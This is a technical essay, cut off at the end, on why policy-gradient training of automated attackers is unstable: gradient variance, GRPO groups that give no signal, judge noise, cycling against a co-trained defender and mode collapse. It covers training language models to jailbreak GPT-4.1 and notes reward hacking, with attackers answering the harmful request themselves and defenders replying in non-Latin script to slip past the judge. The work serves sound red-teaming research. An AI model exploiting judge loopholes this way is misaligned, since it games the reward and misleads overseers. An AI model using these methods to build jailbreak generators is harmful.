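# Why policy gradient training of adversarial generators is unstable: gradient variance, cycling and mode collapse

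## Training a generator by reward against an opponent

An adversarial generator, or *attacker*, is a model that produces inputs meant to cause failures in another system, the *defender*. The inputs can be prompts that draw harmful text out of a chatbot, gusts of wind that topple a simulated robot, or mazes that a navigation program cannot solve. Engineers build attackers to find the defender's weaknesses early and to supply it with training examples. A defender is *frozen* if it stays fixed while the attacker learns, and *co-trained* if it learns at the same time.

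Policy gradient methods train the attacker by trial and reward. The attacker samples an input, the defender responds, a judge scores the outcome, and an update makes high-scoring inputs more likely. This training has a reputation for instability, which can refer to several failures with different causes.

Several fields use this arrangement. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, trained a text generator to fool a discriminator, a second network that learned to tell generated sequences from real ones. In robust control, an adversary applies disturbances to a simulated machine while a controller learns to withstand them. The thesis *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) covers generators that build training environments that expose what a learning agent cannot yet do. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained language models to attack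 a frozen GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, and also to attack a smaller open model that learned at the same time.

### The objective and its gradient

The attacker's *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the probability distribution from which it samples an output $y$. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. The defender, with parameters $\phi$, answers with some response $z$, and the reward $r(y,z)$ is a number, for instance 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. The attacker's objective is its expected reward:

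$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\phi(y)\big],\qquad R_\phi(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_\phi(\cdot\mid y)}\big[r(y,z)\big].$$

Here $D_\phi(\cdot\mid y)$ is the defender's distribution over responses. With rewards of 0 and 1, $J$ is simply the attack success rate per attempt.

If the defender's reward is $-r$, the attacker picks $\theta$ to raise $J$ and the defender picks $\phi$ to lower it. This is a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Real training only approximates this. Bullwinkel and colleagues score an attack between 0 and 1 and give the defender one minus that score, which is zero-sum up to a constant. But they also reward the attacker for coherent prompts that stick to the objective, and the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests. Without the reward for helpfulness, a defender could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

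A toy attacker with three possible attacks is enough to illustrate the methods. The attacks earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 against a frozen defender. These numbers come from a three-action example that *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) uses to compare algorithms. Each attack $k$ has one adjustable score $\theta_k$, and the attacker chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_k}$. At the start all three probabilities are one third, so the expected reward is 0.67.

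How should the scores change? With the defender frozen, $\phi$ can drop out of the notation, and the gradient of $J$ takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) &= \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)\\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].
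\end{aligned}
$$

The first line moves the gradient inside the sum, where it acts only on the probabilities, because the reward of a given output does not depend on $\theta$. The second uses the identity $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$. The result is an average over the attacker's own outputs, so we can estimate it by drawing $N$ outputs, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and taking the mean. This is the *score-function estimator*, called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces it to several groups in the 1960s, before it was used in reinforcement learning.

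Suppose the attacker in the toy case samples its third attack, the bad one. The gradient of that attack's log-probability is $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, and multiplying by the reward of 0.1 gives a small push *towards* the worst attack. Sampling the first attack gives a much larger push towards the best one. Averaged over all three possible samples, the gradient is $(0.11,\ 0.08,\ -0.19)$, which points the right way, but the estimate from a single sample may not.

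For a language model, $y$ is a string of tokens (words or word fragments) and $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. The same gradient formula holds for a conversation of several turns, even though the attacker's later prompts depend on the defender's replies. The probability of the whole exchange is a product of attacker terms and defender terms, and the defender terms do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient of the logarithm. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, in which any environment's unknown dynamics drop out in the same way.

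For attackers with continuous outputs, such as forces on a robot, the estimator is wrong if $\theta$ determines the range of possible outputs. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, with the number itself as the reward. The true gradient is $\tfrac12$, but the estimator's average is $-\tfrac12$. Text generators do not have this problem, since a softmax gives every token some probability.

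### Why not differentiate the reward directly?

The *pathwise gradient* passes derivatives back through every step of the computation, as most of deep learning does. It writes the sample as $y=g(\epsilon,\theta)$, with all the randomness in a noise variable $\epsilon$ whose distribution does not depend on $\theta$, and then differentiates $R(g(\epsilon,\theta))$ with respect to $\theta$ by the chain rule. It is often less noisy than the score-function estimator, but Mohamed and colleagues warn that it is noisier for some sharply peaked rewards.

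One obstacle to training a text generator directly on the discriminator's gradient is that text is discrete. The gradient describes how to change an output slightly so that it scores better, but Yu and colleagues point out that a "slight change" makes little sense for words, because there is probably no token at the new position. They instead treated the generator as a policy and the discriminator's score as its reward. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same approach to train a student model, by policy gradient, to write answers that a discriminator cannot tell from a teacher's. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on that setup and also uses the discriminator's score as a reward. Other work continues to extend pathwise gradients to discrete variables, for example *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete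 Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026).

The other obstacle is that the defender or the judge may be a black box, which would remain a problem even if discrete outputs were handled perfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both the frozen defender and the judge. A model behind a commercial interface returns text, so nobody outside the company can differentiate through it. The score-function estimator needs only the final score, so it works equally well with a simulator, a human rater or a rule that checks a string.

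Besides training a generator with policy gradients, researchers search for attack strings with evolutionary algorithms or, when they have the defender's weights, with its gradients. A trained policy is attractive because it produces new attacks on demand for objectives that were not in its training.

### The standard machinery

The plain estimator is rarely used alone. A *baseline* is a number $b$ subtracted from every reward before the multiplication. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

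$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

If the toy attacker subtracts its average reward of 0.67 from each reward, a sample of the third attack has a weight of $-0.57$ and immediately lowers that attack's probability. The variance of a single-sample gradient estimate, summed over the three scores, falls from 0.35 to 0.054.

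The reward minus the baseline is the output's *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than expected. The toy attacks start with advantages of about $+0.33$, $+0.23$ and $-0.57$, and these values change with the policy. Once the attacker uses its first attack so often that the attacker's average reward exceeds 0.9, the second attack has a negative advantage, even though it works as well as before. In tasks with many steps, each action has its own advantage, and the usual way to estimate it is to train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come. Shen and colleagues estimate that a critic roughly doubles the memory and compute needed for language models, and they say its estimates become unreliable when rewards are sparse or binary, as attack rewards tend to be.

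Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) deals with the size of the step. Sampling is costly, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that doing this with the plain gradient often caused "destructively large policy updates". PPO tracks the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ between an output's current probability and its probability when the batch was sampled, and maximises the average of

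$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and clip holds $\rho$ within the stated range. (For text, $\rho$ is computed token by token.) With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the toy attacker gains nothing more from raising its first attack above a probability of 0.40 on that batch, or from pushing its third below 0.27. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82. The same algorithm with no clipping or penalty averaged $-0.39$, dragged below zero by one task on which it ended up far worse than random. The environments in that comparison were fixed, so it is evidence about step size only; no opponent was adapting.

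Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping and throws out the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 per question in its own experiments) and scores each against the others, using the group's average reward $\bar R$ and the standard deviation $s$ of its rewards:

$$\hat A_i=(R_i-\bar R)/s.$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the appeal of methods without a critic to saved memory and simpler advantage estimates. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, discards the scale of the rewards and keeps only each reward's position within the group. For the toy attacker, if a group of four contains the first attack once, the second twice and the third once, the third attack, worth 0.1, gets an advantage of $-1.72$. If the group contains the first attack three times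 and the second once, the second attack gets almost the same advantage, $-1.73$, although it is worth 0.9. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in this case, so the group contributes no learning signal.

A *KL penalty* charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

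$$J(\theta)-\beta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price. The best policy under this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. For the toy attacker with a uniform reference and $\beta=0.1$, that means 73% on the first attack, 27% on the second and almost nothing on the third; with no penalty the first attack would take everything. PPO for language models usually folds the penalty into the reward of each token, while GRPO adds it to the objective as a separate term. Some recipes drop it, among them *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. The penalty is easy to confuse with the KL term that Schulman and colleagues tested as an alternative to clipping. Theirs measures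 the distance from the policy of one batch ago, so it limits the speed of change and lets the policy drift any distance in the end.

### What it would mean for both players to settle

So far the defender has been fixed, so the attacker has faced an ordinary optimisation problem with a fixed best answer. When the defender also learns, the best attack depends on the defender's current behaviour and can change as the defender is trained.

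The smallest game that shows this is matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin; one wins a point from the other if the sides match, and loses a point if they differ. In attacker's terms: there are two kinds of attack, the defender can guard against one of them at a time, and the attacker scores $+1$ when it picks the unguarded kind and $-1$ otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker uses the first kind and $q$ the probability that the defender guards against it. The attacker's expected reward is

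$$V(p,q)=-(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. If the defender usually guards against the first attack ($q>\tfrac12$), the attacker's best response is to use the second every time. The defender's best response to that is to guard against the second every time, which sends the attacker back to the first. No pair of fixed choices is stable, but a pair of *mixed strategies*, which randomise over several actions, can be. At $p=q=\tfrac12$ neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is an *equilibrium*. Cen and Chi recall von Neumann's 1928 result that the value of such games is the same whichever player commits first, provided both may randomise. A model that samples its outputs already plays a mixed strategy, though training may leave little randomness in it.

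*Exploitability* is the amount that a best-responding opponent could gain against a strategy, compared with equilibrium. An attacker that uses the first attack 80% of the time loses 0.6 points per round on average to a defender that always guards against that attack. At equilibrium the attacker would break even, so its exploitability is 0.6. Training reward can be a poor guide to exploitability. If the defender is guarding only against the second attack, an attacker that always uses the first scores a perfect $+1$ but has the highest possible exploitability.

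### Four failures under one word

Whether training counts as stable depends on how the word is defined. The developers of AdvGame, a system that trains an attacker and a defender together, reported that GRPO was unstable there and chose a method based on preferences between pairs of outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues later made GRPO work in a similar setting and describe every variant they tried as stable, on the evidence that the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests throughout. Yet they also report that the attackers tended to collapse onto a narrow set of framings, which is a form of instability if the term includes mode collapse.

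*Noisy updates* come from estimating the gradient from samples. Two batches sampled from the same policy give different gradients, so the parameters jitter. Using more samples per update reduces the jitter but requires more computation.

In *cycling*, both players keep changing strategy in a loop around the equilibrium, each undoing the other's last gain. It requires a defender that learns, and it can happen even when every gradient is exact, so taking more samples does not stop it. On a reward curve alone, cycling can look just like noise. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the rewards of attacker and defender fluctuate until they converged after about 500 steps, which either cycling or noise could explain.

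*Narrowing*, or mode collapse, occurs when the attacker concentrates on a few kinds of attack although others also work. It can happen without gradient noise and against a defender that isn't learning. It is also the hardest of the three problems to notice, since the attack success rate may rise the whole time. A related problem, entropy collapse, is a loss of randomness in the attacker's choice of tokens. Narrowing can occur without entropy collapse, because an attacker can phrase the same idea in many ways.

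The last is *outright breakdown* of the output, where the attacker stops producing anything that counts as an attempt. The cause may be an oversized step, as in the robot task where the unclipped algorithm scored below a random policy, or a loophole in the scoring. In multi-turn training, Bullwinkel and colleagues often found the attacker answering the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt for the defender. They gave such outputs a prompt score of zero when they could detect them from the formatting. They also set the defender's reward to zero when it answered an English request in a non-Latin script, which the judge would have missed.

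Two simple checks distinguish most cases. Freezing the defender stops cycling, but gradient noise, narrowing and breakdown can still occur. Re-estimating the gradient several times at the same parameters shows how noisy the estimates are. Identifying narrowing or breakdown requires reading the attacks, or at least sorting them by kind.

### The argument to be tested

The usual argument that policy gradients are a troublesome way to train an attacker rests on three independent premises, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the other two.

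1. The gradient estimate gets noisier as the attacker's outputs get larger and its successes rarer.
2. A defender that learns keeps turning the attacker's gradient, so that two players who each follow their own gradient can circle an equilibrium without reaching it.
3. Maximising expected reward favours one attack over many. The toy attacker, left to optimise without a penalty, ends with all its probability on the attack worth 1.0 and none on the one worth 0.9.

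## Why the gradient estimate is noisy

According to the first premise, the score-function estimate is noisy because outputs are large and successes are rare. For a simple attacker with continuous outputs, an exact formula describes how output size affects the noise.

### A Gaussian attacker

Take an attacker that pushes a simulated robot with $d$ forces at once. It samples $y=m+s\epsilon$, where $m$ is a vector of $d$ means, $s$ is a fixed spread and $\epsilon$ holds $d$ independent standard normal draws. Training adjusts $m$. Suppose that the reward is linear in the forces, with slope vector $w$, and call the attacker's current average reward $c$. A sample then earns

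$$R(y)=c+s\,(w\cdot\epsilon),$$

and the true gradient of the average reward with respect to $m$ is simply $w$.

The gradient of the log-probability is $(y-m)/s^2=\epsilon/s$, so the score-function estimate from one sample is

$$\hat g=R(y)\,\frac{\epsilon}{s}=(w\cdot\epsilon)\,\epsilon+\frac{c}{s}\,\epsilon.$$

The average of $\hat g$ is $w$, so the estimate is unbiased. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (Keane and Gao, 2022) measures its variance as the sum of the variances of its components, which equals the average squared length minus the squared length of the average. If we start with $c=0$ and choose axes so that $w$ lies along the first one, the squared length of $\hat g$ is $\|w\|^2\epsilon_1^2(\epsilon_1^2+\dots+\epsilon_d^2)$. The fourth power of a standard normal averages 3 and each of the other $d-1$ products averages 1, so the average squared length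 is $(d+2)\|w\|^2$. Subtracting $\|w\|^2$ gives a variance of $(d+1)\|w\|^2$.

The constant adds $c^2d/s^2$, because $\epsilon$ has average squared length $d$. The cross term contains only odd powers of $\epsilon$ and averages to zero. Altogether

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=(d+1)\|w\|^2+\frac{c^2d}{s^2}.$$

The pathwise gradient has no variance at all in this example. Differentiating the reward through $y=m+s\epsilon$ gives $w$ for every draw of $\epsilon$.

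Suppose $w$ has length 1, there are $d=1000$ forces, and $s=0.1$. If the average reward is zero, the variance is 1,001, so averaging about a thousand samples reduces the noise to the size of the gradient. If the average reward is 1, the variance is about 101,000, and 99% of it comes from that constant average, which carries no information about which way to move.

A nonzero $c$ also changes the kind of error. With $c=0$, the component of $\hat g$ along $w$ is $x^2$, where $x=w\cdot\epsilon$ is a standard normal variable. This is never negative, so each update is mostly perpendicular to $w$ but never points against it. With $c=1$, the component is $x(x+10)$, which is negative when $x$ lies between $-10$ and 0, so half of all samples give an update that points against $w$.

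Roberts and Tedrake, in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, reached the same factor of $d+2$ for a method that perturbs all of a controller's parameters at once. They found that the ratio of the part of each update along the gradient to the part perpendicular to it is $3/(N-1)$ for $N$ parameters. They also ran the method on quadratic cost functions with 2 to 10 parameters. Progress after 100 updates fell steadily as the number of parameters rose, so the ratio tracked learning, at least on these small problems.

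### Why a narrow policy is harder to train

Because $s$ is in the denominator, halving the attacker's spread quadruples the noise from the constant. A narrow policy tries forces that hardly differ, so their rewards hardly differ either. In the example, rewards are about $1\pm0.1$. Only the $\pm0.1$ is useful to the attacker, but the estimator multiplies the whole reward by a random direction. *Variance reduction properties of the reparameterization trick* (2018) reports the effect in a two-coordinate simulation, where the noise in one coordinate's gradient rose as its own spread shrank, but not when the other coordinate's did.

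This is a problem because training against a fixed defender usually rewards narrowing the policy's distribution. Once the attacker has found the best force, any random deviation from it lowers the reward. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied this noise in control problems where they could compute it exactly. They divided the variance of the gradient estimate by the squared length of the true gradient, and found that this ratio typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum, in some cases without limit. Training with exact gradients could make the policy nearly deterministic, but training with sampled gradients often failed to converge.

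In Han and Yang's simplest linear system, the main source of noise is the random starting state. It shifts the reward in ways the policy can't control, so it acts like a constant $c$ that changes from one episode to the next. When the policy's spread is much smaller than that of the starting states, the noise-to-signal ratio grows in proportion to the starting-state variance divided by the policy variance. A language-model attacker faces similar noise when it receives a different objective each time, since some objectives are easier than others. Han and Yang analysed the estimator without a baseline, and adding one that depends on the starting state (or the objective) would remove much of this noise.

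A text attacker samples from a softmax rather than a Gaussian, and the blow-up takes a different form there. Let the attacker choose between an attack that earns $1+c$, with probability $q$, and one that earns $c$. The gradient with respect to the first attack's score is $q(1-q)$, and the variance of a one-sample estimate, divided by the square of that gradient, is

$$\frac{(1+c)^2}{q}+\frac{c^2}{1-q}-1.$$

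With $c=1$, this ratio is 9 when the attacker picks the better attack half the time and 103 when it picks it 99% of the time. The variance itself falls from 0.56 to 0.01 over that range. So as a text policy narrows, its steps get smaller and a smaller part of each step is useful, whereas a Gaussian policy's steps get more erratic as it narrows.

### More random variables, more noise

The dependence on dimension is not limited to linear rewards. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) considers any reward that is a sum of $K$ terms, one for each of $K$ random variables. It assumes that the variables are independent or only weakly correlated, and that the variances of each term and its derivative lie between fixed bounds. Under these conditions, the variance of the score-function estimate for a single variable's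 mean grows in proportion to $K$, while the variance of the pathwise estimate stays bounded. This is because the other $K-1$ terms have zero pathwise derivative with respect to that variable, whereas the score-function estimator multiplies by the total reward and so includes noise from all $K$ terms.

Mohamed and colleagues give a growth rate of $K^2$ for the same kind of sum. In their linear test case, this differs from the result of Rezende and colleagues, who subtract the average reward before multiplying, because Mohamed and colleagues leave it in. The average reward is the mean of a sum of $K$ terms with nonzero means, so it grows with $K$ and its square grows with $K^2$.

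Like sharply peaked rewards, rewards that are a rough function of the sample can make the pathwise gradient noisy (*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, 2015). This can happen in long simulations where a tiny early change has large effects later. An adversary trained to topple a robot is trained to find such situations. The score-function estimator can also be noisy there. Han and Yang prove that its noise can grow exponentially with the length of the episode when the controlled system is unstable.

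### One reward for hundreds of tokens

An adversarial prompt doesn't meet the conditions of Rezende and colleagues. Its tokens depend heavily on one another, and the judge scores the result as a whole, so the reward isn't a sum with one term per token. A weaker result still applies. Keane and Gao prove that the log-probability gradients of different steps are uncorrelated, whatever the dependence between the steps themselves. If $g_t$ is the gradient for token $t$, then a constant reward $c$ contributes noise of

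$$c^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t\|^2,$$

which grows in proportion to the length $T$ if the tokens are alike.

The part of the reward that varies causes a different problem. Suppose a 300-token prompt works because of one sentence. The estimator multiplies the gradient of every token by the same reward, so it reinforces the decisive sentence and also the greeting, the punctuation and any irrelevant detail. Over many samples, the irrelevant tokens appear equally often in successes and failures, so their contributions cancel, but in any one batch they don't fully cancel and add noise to the gradient estimate.

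Reusing a batch for several updates makes prompt length matter more. An exact correction for the change in policy would weight each output by the ratio $\rho$ for the whole prompt, which is a product of one ratio per token. Mohamed and colleagues show that when the factors are independent, such a product tends to zero in almost every sample as the number of factors grows. Its average stays at 1 only because a few samples have enormous values.

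For example, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a typical token has become about 10% more or less likely. Over 300 tokens, the product of the ratios has a median of 0.22 and a variance of 19. A hundred reused prompts then give about as much information as five fresh ones. PPO avoids the product by using a separate ratio for each token, but this ignores how the rest of the output has changed.

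*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) compared gradient estimators on a small test problem, moving Gaussian distributions towards the maximum of a known function. Score-function updates were noisy and sometimes failed to reach the maximum, while pathwise updates were stable. Reweighting old samples made the score-function noise much worse, and clipping the weights prevented catastrophic failures but didn't reduce the variance by much.

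If the defender is learning too, the stored rewards become outdated, because they come from the defender as it was when the batch was sampled. The ratio corrects only for changes in the attacker's policy.

### When success is rare

Suppose an attack either works or fails, and the attacker currently produces working attacks with probability $p$. Setting $c=0$ and $q=p$ in the two-attack formula gives a relative variance of $1/p-1$. At a success rate of 1% that is 99, so it takes about a hundred samples to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. Subtracting the average reward only lowers the relative variance to 97. The estimate is this noisy because nearly all the information is in the successes, which are rare.

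In GRPO rare success has a more drastic effect, because a group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing. If the $G$ samples in a group succeed independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$(1-p)^G+p^G.$$

The first term covers groups in which every attack fails, the second those in which every attack works.

| Success rate | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
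| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |

With groups of 16, a success rate below about 4.2% leaves most groups without a signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which derives the same formula for models trained on checkable answers, puts the share of groups without a signal at 85% at the worst point of training. Success can also be too common. As the last row of the table shows, an attacker that beats a weak defender 95% of the time gets no signal from as many groups as one that succeeds 5% of the time.

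The $p$ in the formula applies to one prompt, which for an attacker usually means one objective. An attacker that always succeeds on half of its objectives and never on the rest has an overall success rate of 50% but gets no signal from any group. The average success rate can therefore hide the problem. The measured share of groups that give no signal is often high. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models with groups of 8 on fixed mathematics and logic problems, which had exact answers and no opponent. Under ordinary GRPO, between 37% and 53% of the groups contained both right and wrong answers, so the other 47% to 63% gave no signal.

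*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that in groups that do give a signal, with rewards of 0 and 1, each success receives an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^-$ and $n^+$ are the numbers of failures and successes in the group. A single success among 16 attempts gets $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$, and each failure gets about $-0.26$. If that success was luck, the update still reinforces it with a large weight.

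The update for the whole group is not large, though. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that it equals the average log-probability gradient of the successes minus that of the failures, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation is 0.24 for one success in 16 and 0.5 for an even split. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multipliers would be 0.06 and 0.25, so the division enlarges the update about fourfold for one success in 16 but only twofold for an even split. With only one success, the average for the successes comes from a single sample, so the accidents of its wording are not averaged out.

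### What an opponent adds

Nothing so far has needed an adversary. A model that learns to solve hard mathematics problems also writes long outputs and rarely succeeds, but its reward for a given answer is at least always the same. An attacker's reward usually isn't, because the defender samples its responses. The variance of a single reward splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\operatorname{Var}_y\big(R(y)\big)+\mathbb{E}_y\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid y)\big].$$

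Some of the variance in results comes from differences between attacks, which the attacker needs to learn about, and some comes from the defender giving different answers to the same attack. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a variance of 0.21 from the defender's randomness alone, so one trial is weak evidence of whether it is better than a prompt that works 20% of the time.

In the Gaussian example, reward noise that has variance $v$ and doesn't depend on the sampled action changes the extra term to $(c^2+v)\,d/s^2$, because it enters Roberts and Tedrake's analysis in the same place as the constant $c$. With the earlier numbers and $v=0.25$, the defender's randomness adds 25,000 to the variance. A baseline can cancel $c$ but not the noise, which is different on every trial. The attacker's developers can reduce the noise by querying the defender several times per attack and averaging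 the results, if their query budget allows it. In a conversation of several turns, the randomness builds up because each reply changes what the attacker writes next.

The judge adds errors of its own. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) works out their effect on GRPO for a judge whose score is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Subtracting the group's average leaves nearly all of this noise in place; its variance falls only from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2(1-1/G)$. If an output is truly better than its group's average by $\Delta$, its advantage has the right sign with probability

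$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $G=16$ and an output that is better by half of $\sigma$, this is 70%. In the other 30% of cases the update makes a better-than-average attack less likely.

When successful attacks are rare, even small error rates in a yes-or-no judge are serious. Suppose 1% of attacks really work, and the judge recognises all of them but also passes 2% of the failures. Then two thirds of the recorded successes are false. These false successes also hide how little signal there is. In groups of 16 attacks, they reduce the share of groups with equal rewards from 85% to 62%, but most of the groups with unequal rewards contain only false successes. More samples will average out random errors, but if the judge reliably passes a certain kind of failure, the reward is wrong rather than noisy, and more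 samples only teach the attacker to produce that failure.

A defender that learns also changes the attacker's success rate. Suppose 30% of attacks succeed at first, and training the defender lowers that to 5% and then to 1%. With groups of 16, the share of groups that give no signal rises from 0.3% to 44% to 85%, with no change in the attacker's algorithm or batch size. Meanwhile, a baseline learned from past rewards goes out of date. If it is still 0.3 when the average reward has fallen to 0.05, the difference of 0.25 acts as a new constant offset. GRPO avoids this particular error because it computes its average from the current group.

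Mohamed and colleagues point out that in any system that learns its own reward function, the variance of a gradient estimator changes as that function changes, so an estimator that works well early in training may be a poor choice later. When the opponent adapts, a batch size tuned in the first hundred steps may be inadequate in the next hundred.

### The objection from pretrained models

Developers routinely train very large language models with policy gradients, even though a 300-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 involves 15 million token scores. This would hardly be possible if noise grew with the nominal size of the output.

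*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) suggested that the size of the vocabulary was a core reason why reinforcement learning on text was unstable, and introduced a version of PPO that masks out the less likely tokens. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues disagreed in *Back to Basics* (2024), arguing that the evidence for destructive variance came from models that started from random or weak initialisations. A pretrained model given a prompt, they said, puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step.

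Their experiments support this. PPO has a setting that trades variance against bias in the advantage estimate. The value with the most variance and least bias gave the highest reward, and reward fell steadily as they reduced the variance. Removing PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference, and when it was on, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Plain REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets.

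A short calculation shows why the vocabulary matters so little. Measured in the scores that feed the softmax, the average squared length of one token's log-probability gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t\|^2=1-\sum_v\pi(v)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This can't exceed 1, however many tokens there are. It is 0.9 if the model is choosing evenly between ten tokens, and about 0.02 if one token has 99% of the probability. For a prompt of 300 tokens and a constant reward of 1, the noise is therefore about 270 in the first case and about 6 in the second. Length still counts, but mainly through the tokens at which the model has a real choice.

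So the noise depends on how many choices the attacker leaves open, which after pretraining is far fewer than the nominal dimension of its output. The problem of rare success remains, because Ahmadian and colleagues took their rewards from a fixed model that gives every output a graded score. They had neither groups of identical failures nor an opponent whose answers and weaknesses vary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that when rewards vary little across a model's own outputs, the expected gradient itself vanishes, not only the accuracy of its estimate. Even unlimited samples would therefore not help an attacker whose every attempt is refused.

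The concentration that keeps the noise down also makes rare successful attacks hard to learn. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) notes that REINFORCE updates unlikely tokens only weakly, even when they are correct. In the softmax case, the expected push on an attack with probability $\pi_k$ is $\pi_k(R_k-\bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the attacker's average reward. Suppose one attack always works, everything else fails, and the attacker picks the working one once in a thousand tries. The expected push is about 0.001, and a batch of 256 samples has only a 23% chance of containing that attack. This is a serious limitation for an attacker because developers have usually trained the defender against the obvious attacks already, and the ones that still work may well be among those a pretrained model rarely writes.

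## Reducing the noise, and what that leaves unsolved

Most remedies for a noisy gradient subtract a baseline from the reward or average over more samples. Some leave the average gradient unchanged, while others bias it to get a steadier estimate, which can help early in training but hurt more later.

### Which number to subtract

The simplest baseline is the attacker's average reward, tracked over recent batches. In the Gaussian example it brings the variance down from about 101,000 to 1,001, and no other constant does better. In general, though, the average reward isn't the best constant. For a single output with log-probability gradient $g=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, the formula that Keane and Gao derive for the variance-minimising baseline reduces to

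$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\|g\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]}.$$

This is an average reward in which outputs with longer gradients count for more. If all the gradients have the same length, it equals the ordinary average. The toy attacker's gradients all have the same length at the start, when its three attacks are equally likely, so 0.67 was the best number to subtract there.

Once some outputs are much likelier than others, the two averages can differ a lot. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, give a two-armed bandit in which the average reward is a worse baseline than none. Put in attacker's terms, one attack always works and earns 1, the other always fails and earns 0, and a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of the working one. The log-probability gradient is $1-p$ for the working attack and $-p$ for the failing one. Without a baseline, the one-sample estimate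 has variance $p(1-p)^3$. If we subtract the exact average reward, which is $p$, the variance becomes $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$, and this is larger whenever $p$ exceeds $\tfrac23$. At $p=0.9$ the estimates look like this:

| Baseline | Estimate if the attack works (90%) | Estimate if it fails (10%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9, the average reward | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
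| 0.1, from the formula for $b^*$ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

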